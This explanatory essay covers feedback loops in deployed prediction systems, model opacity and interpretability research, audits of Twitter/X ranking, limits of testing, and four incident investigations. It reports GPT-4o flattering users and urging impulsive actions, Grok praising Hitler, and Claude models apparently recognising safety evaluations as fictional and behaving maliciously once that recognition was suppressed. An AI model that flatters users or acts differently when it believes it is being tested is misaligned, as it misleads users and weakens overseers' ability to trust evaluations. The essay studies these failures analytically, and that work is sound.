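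Suppose that a program forecasts how many sepsis cases a ward will record each month. Without a forecast, doctors would diagnose 10. When the forecast is higher, staff test more patients, and every two forecast cases lead to one extra diagnosis. Each month the program takes the latest count as its next forecast, θ:

θ(t+1) = 10 + 0.5θ(t)

Starting from 0, the forecasts run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and settle at 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Each round of retraining halves the remaining distance to 20. If each forecast case led to 1.2 extra diagnoses instead of 0.5, the forecasts would run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and keep rising, limited in practice only by the number of patients on the ward who could be diagnosed.

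A forecast of 20 is performatively stable, meaning that the data it produces give no reason to change it. The ward's staff would see a program that is exactly right every month, but they wouldn't know whether the ten extra patients diagnosed were real cases that doctors used to miss or healthy people given antibiotics they didn't need, since the total would be 20 either way.

Under suitable conditions, retraining does settle on a model that is close to the best available. But it can also settle on the worst. Take an invented bus company that can run up to 4 buses an hour on a route. Passengers come if the service is good, so that demand is z = 0.75θ, where θ is now the average number of buses. The company's profit, in some convenient unit, is

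zθ − θ²/2

For any fixed demand z, profit is highest when θ = z, so the company's software sets next month's service equal to this month's demand. With 4 buses the demand is 3, so the software cuts the service to 3. Demand then drops to 2.25, and the software cuts the service again. As this repeats, service shrinks towards zero, and profit falls from 3 × 4 − 16/2 = 4 towards zero.

Every cut was the best response to the demand the company had just observed, and the final forecast, that nobody will take the bus, is correct. But if demand is always 0.75θ, profit is 0.25θ², so running no buses is the least profitable choice the company could have made. The software never detects this because it models demand as if it depended only on passengers, when it also depends on the timetable.

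*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example of this kind. Performative risk is the loss a model incurs on the data that appear once it is in use. In the example, methods that look for stable points converge to the maximum of this risk when the strength of the data's response to the model falls in a certain middle range. For the bus company, that range is 0.5 to 1. Below 0.5, closing the route really is best, and above 1, the software would add buses until it reached the limit.

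Accurate predictions don't rule out the problem either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that a model can have the highest possible performative risk even when its predictions are calibrated to the outcomes they bring about, including within many subgroups.

### When does retraining help?

If the world has changed independently of the system, newer data can correct the model. The second version of Epic's sepsis model, which each hospital fine-tunes on its own past patients, did better than the first at all four sites that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. AUROC rose from 0.65–0.84 to 0.82–0.92, and the share of alarms that were true, at 60% sensitivity, rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. Epic had also switched to a different type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its method, so the improvement can't be attributed to local data alone. By August 2025,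 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 still had the old one.

Retraining is not always the right repair. If sepsis has only become rarer, the hospital may just need to recalibrate the risk scores. If laboratory results arrive too late, someone should fix the delay, because a model retrained on incomplete records would adapt to a fault that may be temporary. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause first and treating retraining as one option.

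Feedback makes the new data misleading. Kopanitsa warns that an alarm which leads to earlier treatment can change the outcomes that staff later use to judge it. Suppose 40 out of 100 patients with certain symptoms would develop sepsis without early treatment. The alarm goes off for any risk above 20%, doctors give antibiotics, and only 10 develop it. If the hospital retrains the model on that year's records alone, the estimated risk falls to 10% and the alarm stops going off for these symptoms. The next year 40 patients develop sepsis, and after retraining the alarm goes off again. The model fits the latest records each time, but every second year the alarm doesn't go off for patients who need early treatment.

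In lending, the same mechanism can make an error permanent. Bank B from the loan example refuses anyone who earns less than 45, because a borrower on 42 once defaulted and one on 48 repaid. It therefore gets new repayment records only from borrowers who earn at least 45. If one on 46 repays, retraining moves the cut-off to (42 + 46) / 2 = 44, and more good loans can bring it closer to 42. The cut-off can never go below 42 while the old default stays on record. Applicants on 40 might all be reliable, but the bank will never find out because it will never lend to them.

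The bank could break the loop by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off and seeing who repays, though it would lose some money on those who default. A hospital could learn what effect its alarm has by withholding it from some patients at random, but that is much harder to justify if the alarm is saving lives.

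## Why can the operator not predict behaviour by inspecting the system?

Before release, operators cannot tell from a system's weights which applicants it will refuse or which patients it will miss. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three reasons for this: companies and governments keep systems secret, most people lack the technical skill to understand them, and the systems compute with far more quantities at once than a person can reason about.

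The problem is usually called opacity, and how opaque a system is depends on who is looking. The hospital with the assistant on its website faces all three obstacles. It could avoid the secrecy by choosing a model with public weights, and it could hire people with the right skills. The developer already has the weights, the training data and the specialists, so it faces only the third obstacle, which no disclosure rule or training course removes.

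### Why a weight has no fixed meaning

Anyone could interpret the cut-off in the loan program, since θ = 30 meant that the bank refused people who earned less than 30. A single weight in a neural network has no such meaning. The network consists of small units called neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. The smallest possible case has one neuron, with a weight w going in and a weight v coming out:

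output = v × max(0, w × x)

With w = 2 and v = 3, an input of x = 5 gives 30. With w = 6 and v = 1 it also gives 30, and the two networks agree on every other input too, including negative ones, for which both give zero. Someone who knows only that w is 2 cannot tell how large the output will be for a positive input, because it also depends on v.

In a model with hundreds of billions of weights, the effect of each one depends on many others and on the text the model is processing, so an operator cannot predict the model's behaviour by reading the weights. The order of the neurons is also arbitrary. Ten neurons in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders, and each order gives a different file with exactly the same behaviour.

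Researchers therefore mostly study activations, the numbers that neurons produce while the model processes a particular text. These are hard to interpret because many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, according to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic. The suspected cause of this mixing is superposition, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

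An invented model with two neurons can represent three concepts in this way. (For simplicity, its activations can be negative.)

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners | 1 | 0 |
| Football | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A person can test for a concept by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's row and adding the results. A text about blood thinners scores 1 for blood thinners and −0.5 for both football and French. Texts about the other two concepts follow the same pattern, so a positive score always identifies the right concept. But a person who looks only at neuron 1 and sees −0.5 can't tell whether the text is about football or French.

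This works as long as few concepts occur together. A text about blood thinners and football produces activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and both concepts score 0.5, which is weaker but still positive. If a text involves all three concepts, their contributions cancel to give activations of zero, and the model can't distinguish it from a text that involves none. Real models have thousands of neurons in each layer and can keep far more concepts apart, but nobody has written down the rows of their tables, so anyone who wants to interpret these models has to find the rows first.

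### Tracing one answer

Circuit tracing, the method of Ameisen and colleagues, starts by looking for those rows. The researchers train a second network to reproduce what the model's neurons do, using a much larger set of units called features. The training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

where λ is a number that the researchers choose. The penalty pushes the second network to use only a few features at a time, about a hundred per token, and in many cases these turn out to match concepts that people recognise. The researchers trained up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

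Next, the researchers replaced the model's neurons with the features and checked whether the result still behaved like the original. With the largest set of features, the replacement for the 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. They had left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. It's still a large gap for anyone hoping to use the replacement to predict the original.

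To study a single prompt, the researchers close the gap artificially. They add the leftover error back in, so that the output matches exactly, and they freeze attention, the part of the model that moves information from one word to another. The contribution of one feature to another is then

A = a × w

where a is how active the first feature is and w is the strength of the connection between them. If a feature with an activation of 2 has a connection of 0.4 to another, it contributes 0.8. Because the contributions simply add up, the researchers can follow an answer back to the words of the prompt. The full graph can have millions of connections, so they prune it, which removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. Finally, they strengthen or suppress some features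 in the original model, to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. It generally did, with some deviations.

In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each promoting the first letter of its word in the right position. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that "National" affects where the model directs its attention, which the method can't explain because it freezes attention.

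This explains how a model produced an answer, which nobody could have done a few years earlier. But it covers only one prompt that the model has already answered, and an operator wants to know about future prompts. An exact match in output also doesn't prove that the graph describes the mechanism correctly, as the two small networks with w = 2 and w = 6 show.

### Words the model doesn't write

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, look for something more limited: the words that a model is in a position to use, whether or not it writes them. At each layer, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers calculate how a slight change in h would alter the state at the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand texts to get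 a table J for each layer. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, the readout is

word scores = W × J × h

where W is the model's own table for turning its final state into a score for every word. The words with the highest scores are the ones that h would, on average, lead the model to use.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that needed an unspoken step like this, such replacements produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. While Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers.

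Typically about 25 of these word directions were active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. But they can affect its behaviour more than that share suggests. When the researchers split the internal representation of a concept in two, the part made of word directions held 6–7% of the variation. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5%.

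Sonnet 4.5 does other tasks without using the word directions. When it was given a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in its readout. After "French" was swapped in, the model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, it broke lines at about the right width, which requires some measure of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. So an operator who finds no worrying word in the readout has little assurance that the model isn't using the corresponding information. The method also misses many concepts that need more than one token, and it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

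Many models write out reasoning before answering, but that reasoning is also only a partial record of the computation. For example, Sonnet 4.5 could compute 3² − 2 internally while copying a sentence about a painting.

Both methods require access to the weights, so a hospital that rents a closed model can't use either. Most of these results concern Anthropic's closed models, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments, but they can try the methods on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for this and said the graphs reveal a model's steps only "partially".

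### What Twitter could measure but not explain

Twitter's recommender shows how much a company can learn about its own system with full access and a very large experiment. When Twitter began to rank its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena et al., 2021) compares these users with a sample of another 4% of users, who had the ranked timeline. The two groups had about 11.6 million and 46.5 million people, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*.

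The researchers, most of whom worked at Twitter, took 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries and counted who saw their tweets between April and August 2020. They defined amplification as

(share of the ranked group that saw the tweets / share of the chronological group that saw them) − 1

so 0% means equal reach and 100% means double. In Canada the Liberals had 43% and the Conservatives 167%. In the United Kingdom Labour had 112% and the Conservatives 176%. The largest mainstream party of the right had significantly more amplification than its rival on the left in six of the seven countries, and Germany showed no significant difference. Far-left and far-right parties generally had less amplification than moderate ones.

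For individual politicians, however, party made no significant difference. Both findings can be true, because politicians may share an audience. Suppose that two parties have two politicians each, and that ranking doubles every politician's reach from 100 people to 200, so all four have the same individual score. On the chronological timeline, no one follows both politicians of either party, so each party reaches 200 people. On the ranked timeline, the first party's politicians reach 400 different people, and the party's amplification is 100%. The second party's politicians have 100 people in common, so together they reach 300, and the party's amplification is 50%.

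Huszár and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the experiment. People on the chronological timeline still saw tweets that users of the ranked timeline had shared, so the true effect is probably larger. Twitter had also used earlier differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the system under study kept changing, partly because of the experiment.

Twitter published the results and said explaining the pattern was "a significantly more difficult question", because it came from the interaction between people and the platform. The ranking model might have learned something that gave right-wing parties an advantage whatever they posted. Or those parties might have been better at writing tweets that people respond to, in which case the model would have amplified anyone who wrote that way. The company said only the first would be a problem, and that it needed more analysis to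 tell which explanation was right.

The study measured the ranking model's effects and didn't try to inspect its internals, so it doesn't prove that inspection would have failed. But Twitter owned the code, weights and data, had run the system for five years, and still couldn't say whether it treated parties unequally.

Outsiders have since measured related patterns without access to the weights. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, found that new accounts saw a right-leaning selection of posts by default around the 2024 US election. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that ranking by engagement favoured tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

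### What the published code left out

Twitter released much of its recommender's code on 31 March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) quotes a post in which Musk claimed that anyone interested could now determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

The core of the ranking was a sum over the things a user might do with a post:

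score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Here a "weight" is a number that Twitter's staff set by hand to decide how much a like or a reply should count. The probabilities came from a learned model. Twitter didn't release that model or the data behind it, so nobody outside could calculate the score of a real post for a real user. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He considered it an inherent limit of publishing code, since releasing the models and data would violate users' privacy. He added that models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than models trained with the same algorithm on different data. The two banks with one loan program and two cut-offs are a small example of this.

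Narayanan considered the list of hand-set weights the most valuable disclosure, though it wasn't in the code. Twitter kept the weights separately because it changed them often, and it had already updated the published file once by the time he wrote. The code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. But nobody could deduce from this how many more readers those subscribers got, because a higher score affects what users see and click on, which affects later predictions.

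X, formerly Twitter, published a new version of its recommender's source code in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk promised monthly releases with notes on the changes. The new recommender uses a model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, and X (2026) says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. The code is therefore easier to read, but it determines less of what people see, because more of that now depends on the model's learned weights.

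In May 2026 X released a small trained model, so outsiders can now run the ranking from start to finish. This partly answers Narayanan's objection. But the model, which X calls "mini", has only two layers, and nothing guarantees that it ranks posts in the same order as the model X uses.

The hand-set weights remain the most informative part. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that X published new ones in August 2026, cutting the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. A post with a 4% predicted chance of a reply used to get 0.54 points for it and now gets 0.20. If nothing else has changed, that post now ranks below one that earns 0.30 points from other kinds of engagement. Outsiders can thus work out which kinds of engagement X rewards and how much, but they can't work out which posts a given person will see, although Musk had claimed they could.

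### How much can testing establish?

An operator that can't read a system can still run it and look at the answers, but it can't try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, so the operator has to test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

Suppose the hospital tests its assistant on 10,000 questions, drawn at random from those that patients really ask, and finds no dangerous answers. If the assistant fails at a rate p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. This equals 5% when

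p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%, which is called the 95% upper bound. At any higher failure rate, the hospital would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests.

A failure rate of 0.03% comes to 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. Cursor's Tab model handles 100 million requests in about six hours. The true number of failures could also be zero, and the tests can't distinguish between the two. To lower the bound to 100 failures in 100 million uses, the operator would need 3 million tests without a failure. If an expert needs a minute to judge each answer, that's 50,000 hours of work.

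The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose every test question was in English, but 1% of later questions are in Portuguese. The bound doesn't apply to the Portuguese questions, so 100 million uses could include up to a million failures beyond those it allows for. The hospital might notice a new language, but it would have more trouble noticing that patients had started to ask about a new drug.

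People who want a system to fail are a further problem because they don't choose their questions at random. If a dangerous answer comes up once in a million ordinary conversations, testers will probably miss it, but someone who finds wording that triggers it can use that wording repeatedly and post it online for others. Trolls exploited Tay's "repeat after me" function in much the same way.

A test can even be unrepresentative because the system behaves differently when tested. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in their readouts from Claude models during safety evaluations. When they suppressed these internal representations, the models sometimes behaved maliciously in ways they otherwise hadn't. A clean record in such an evaluation is therefore weaker evidence than the formula implies. The operator can't discover this by counting failures, and in this case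 a partial view of the models' internals was more useful than more tests would have been.

The bound applies only to the version the hospital tested. After an update, the hospital has to start counting again, but it may not know about the update, and it may be unable to explain why the new version answers differently.

### When is measured reliability enough?

One can reply that people rely on many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They knew from experience what it did, and patients who refused it until someone found the mechanism would have endured pain it could have relieved. On this view, an operator should ask how often a system fails and how badly, and leave its inner workings to researchers.

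The history of Epic's sepsis model supports this. The Michigan researchers found its faults by counting the cases it missed, without needing to understand its weights. A hospital that understood every weight but never counted missed cases could still have had poor results from the model.

An aspirin tablet bought this year contains the same molecule as one from 1971, so decades of evidence still apply to it, but a language model may be a few weeks old, and its operator may change the prompt tomorrow. Drug trials also have a version of the Portuguese problem, since a drug can harm kinds of patients the trial left out, so doctors and manufacturers keep reporting side effects after approval. An operator that relies on measured reliability likewise has to keep reporting failures for as long as the system runs.

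The harm a failure can do also matters. Programmers see each of Tab's suggestions before accepting it, and a bad one wastes only a second or two, so Cursor can just measure the acceptance rate. A patient who follows wrong advice about a blood thinner may have a stroke or bleed during surgery, and the hospital may never connect this to the chat, in which case the measured failure rate won't include it. The hospital would therefore do better to have the assistant send all questions about stopping medication to the surgical team. It can enforce this with a hand-written rule, outside the model, that catches any message naming a drug on a list. Staff can read the rule and predict what it will do, though it will miss messages that misspell the drug's name.

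Some people are also owed a reason for a decision. An applicant refused by a bank may want to know what to change before applying again, or whether the bank made a mistake. The bank can truthfully tell her that its model is right about 99% of applicants, but that doesn't help her find out whether she is in the other 1%.

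## How have developers traced unexpected behaviour to its cause?

A developer that couldn't predict a fault may still be able to find its cause. The basic method is to change one part of the system, keep everything else the same, and see whether the fault goes away. In the notation y ~ p_θ(y | s, r, m, x), an engineer might change the system prompt s while keeping the weights θ and the test questions x fixed.

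In an ablation, engineers remove one component, such as a line of the prompt, and rerun the same tests. In a rollback, they put an earlier version back into service. They can also compare users who already have different versions, which takes little work but is less reliable because the two groups may differ in other ways.

Four investigations show how far these methods go.

| Product | What people noticed | Cause the company named | From first reports to published account |
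|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025–26 | Goblins in its metaphors | A reward signal in training | More than five months |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery | Several training changes combined | One week |
| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Worse programming | A setting, a bug and a prompt line | About seven weeks |
| Grok, July 2025 | Praise for Hitler | Old instructions that an update restored | Three days |

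The companies wrote all four accounts themselves. They had the logs, weights and training data, which outsiders lacked, but they also had reputations to protect. Outsiders checked parts of each account, with mixed results.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI's staff looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to count those too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, and the company found the connection to its training only after GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often.

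The first clue came from comparing users. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, that makes goblins

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as common with Nerdy as without it. If ChatGPT had merely picked up a fashion from the internet, the goblins should have been spread more evenly. But the prompt might have been enough to cause them, or people who choose a personality called Nerdy might just talk more about fantasy games.

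OpenAI then examined the reinforcement learning, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare the scores of responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of other responses to the same task. Because the task was the same, differences in what users like to talk about couldn't affect the result. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets.

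The reward explains the mentions of goblins in Nerdy responses. However, training applied it only when the Nerdy prompt was present, and mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt.

An invented model with two weights shows how a reward can spill over in this way. The score for using a creature word is a + b × n, where n is 1 with the Nerdy prompt and 0 without it. For a rare word, the probability is roughly proportional to e raised to that score. While the prompt is on, raising a has the same effect as raising b, so training raises both equally. If each rises by 0.5, mentions increase by a factor of e¹ ≈ 2.7 with the prompt and e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 without it. OpenAI found nearly equal factors, which in this model would mean that almost all of the change was in a, the weight that both conditions share.

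Later training could reinforce the habit, because developers reuse model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to Codex's prompt telling the model never to talk about them unless they were relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* describes how users found the line and discussed it in public before OpenAI published its explanation.

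The evidence fits together well, though OpenAI didn't report the most direct test, which would be to train two models that differ only in the Nerdy reward. *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an outsider's experiment that pointed the other way. It involved about an hour of trying to get several GPT models to mention goblins. Asked ten times for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. The post treats this as evidence against a training artefact and leans slightly towards the idea that coding personas sometimes lead the models to mention goblins.

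Asking short questions for an hour is a poor way to detect a habit that appears in metaphors. Even if three in every thousand responses mentioned a goblin, someone who read ten responses would have a 97% chance of seeing none. OpenAI, by contrast, could count words across all of ChatGPT's traffic.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained almost immediately that it flattered them. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). OpenAI acknowledged that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

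The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and in an A/B test, where a small share of users get the new version, people preferred it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that these users were also more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt off and set up a chat channel to discuss the flattery. OpenAI's launch checks had no test for sycophancy, its word for this behaviour, so the only evidence against the update was the testers' impression. The company launched it anyway and later called that "the wrong call".

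In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first said the model had become flattering because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it gave a more complicated explanation. The update had combined several changes, including to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

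The two responses from the first section, P, which corrects the user's mistake, and Q, which goes along with it, show how this can happen. If a is the weight on user approval and 1 − a the weight on accuracy, their scores are

P: 0.9(1 − a) + 0.3a = 0.9 − 0.6a
Q: 0.5(1 − a) + 0.9a = 0.5 + 0.4a

and training favours P as long as a is below 0.4. Suppose a starts at 0.2, and a developer has three candidate changes that each add 0.1. Tested alone, each change brings a to 0.3, where P still wins by 0.72 to 0.62. With all three, a is 0.5 and Q wins by 0.7 to 0.6. Three teams could each have reported, correctly, that their change was safe.

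To find out whether something like this happened, OpenAI would have had to train versions with some of the changes and without others. Each combination needs its own training run, so three changes would require 2³ = 8 runs and ten would require 1,024. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have played a part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which teams examined the parts of the update and found one cause, too much weight on the exchanges that users liked. Feedback mattered in both accounts, but they differ on whether fixing it alone would have been enough.

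The rollback doesn't show which part of the update caused the flattery either, because it restored every part of the old version at once. It can show only that the fault came in with the update. OpenAI had also edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, before it began restoring the earlier model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, so either step could have caused any improvement users noticed on Monday afternoon.

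Comparing two versions can also give the older one too much credit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version, to which OpenAI had just returned. OpenAI kept that version because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing March with April could therefore explain why the flattery got worse, but it wouldn't reveal what caused the flattery already present in March, because both versions would share those causes.

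### Three faults in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programming with its Claude models. From early March 2026, users reported that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced these problems to three changes, none of which altered the models' weights.

| Change | In effect | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
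| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, unless the user chose another level |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | The same models, in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Prompt line limiting the length of responses | 16 to 20 April | The same models and the new Opus 4.7 |

The company says it could rule out the model early because customers using it through the API were unaffected. That left the software and instructions around the model, but the overlapping dates made the causes there hard to find.

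Anthropic restored Claude's default effort setting to high on 7 April, but users' complaints could have led to opposite conclusions about whether this helped. For example, two programmers might both have worked without trouble the next morning. If one then returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour, Claude would have started forgetting why it made its earlier edits. From his complaint, Anthropic might have concluded that the effort setting had been harmless, since restoring it hadn't helped. His colleague, who hadn't left her session idle, would have said that restoring it fixed everything. Neither would have had a problem on 12 April, but both would have had one on 17 April. If Anthropic had plotted complaints like these by date, no single change would have explained when they rose and fell.

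Anthropic traced a bug in Claude Code to a feature meant to save time and money. The feature was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user came back after an hour, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions that staff ran. Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later gave the faulty code and the surrounding code to two of their own models, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

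Engineers investigated the third fault by ablation, removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of evaluations. The prompt told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, no more than 100 in a final response. Weeks of tests before the launch had found nothing wrong with it, but one of the broader evaluations showed a 3% drop.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 80% of programming tasks, and a bad line in the prompt lowers this to 77%. An engineer would need about 1,500 separate tasks for each version for the gap to reach two standard errors. An engineer who runs enough evaluations will also eventually see a 3% drop by chance. Here the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance less likely. Anthropic says the line hurt performance "in combination with other prompt changes", so removing it was a repair,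 but the line may not have been the whole cause.

Some users doubted that the list was complete. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), written mostly by Claude, analysed 6,852 session files and measured how many files Claude read for each edit it made. The ratio was 6.6 up to 12 February, 2.8 over the next three and a half weeks, and 2.0 after that. The decline therefore began before the first of Anthropic's three changes.

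According to the analysis, the cause was a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) that this setting affected only the display, and that the missing text had probably skewed the analysis. But he also named a change that isn't in Anthropic's post-mortem. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude had begun to set the length of its own reasoning.

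That or the new model itself, Opus 4.6, could explain the February decline. The user also ran more sessions at a time, with one to three in February and five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. In the notation used earlier, θ, the settings and x all changed within about a month. The ratio had also dropped from 21.8 in the first week on record to 6.3 in the second, while the user was still happy with Claude, so it seems to vary a lot for reasons unrelated to quality.

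InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions another complaint, from a Reddit user who said that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

Many users instead suspected a shortage of computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic at first attributed the changes to a wish for faster responses and to feedback about token use. It told her that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but also that the faults had "specific technical causes". These statements can both be true, since removing a prompt line can show that the line made Claude worse at programming, but not why someone at Anthropic wanted shorter responses.

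### Grok's old instructions

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on X, praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, paused it that evening and published an explanation on 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that prepares Grok's input had brought back old instructions, which were live for 16 hours. xAI then ran ablations to find the lines responsible. It blamed those that told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

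Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* quotes the company as saying this was "independent of the underlying language model". In one sense that may well be right, because if the weights were the same on 7 and 8 July, a change in them can't have caused the outburst.

But the lines xAI blamed don't mention Jews or Hitler. A model could follow an instruction to be engaging and offend the politically correct by making rude jokes about vegans. Why Grok praised Hitler instead depends on what it had come to associate with such instructions during training. An ablation of the prompt compares

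p_θ(y | s with the lines, x) and p_θ(y | s without the lines, x)

with the same θ on both sides. It can show that the lines mattered to this model, but it can't show how much the model mattered. For that, xAI would have had to give the same lines to a model with different training.

In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, which told it to give a specific response on a political topic. That instruction accounts for most of what Grok wrote, so much less about its training is left to explain.

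Experts interviewed for *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) thought that both Grok's training and its instructions had probably contributed to its behaviour in July. One of them, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, noted that Grok had learned partly from posts on X, where misinformation is common. Outsiders could not trace the cause much further. xAI publishes Grok's prompts but has disclosed little about its training data, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

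xAI's explanation has other gaps. Over the weekend of 4 July, before the faulty update, the company had deliberately told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The revised prompt that xAI published after the incident included a similar line, but required good evidence for such claims. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Trolls provoked some of the posts, but Engadget notes that Grok also brought up the Nazis unprompted. The historian Angus Johnston called the company's explanations "easily falsified", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

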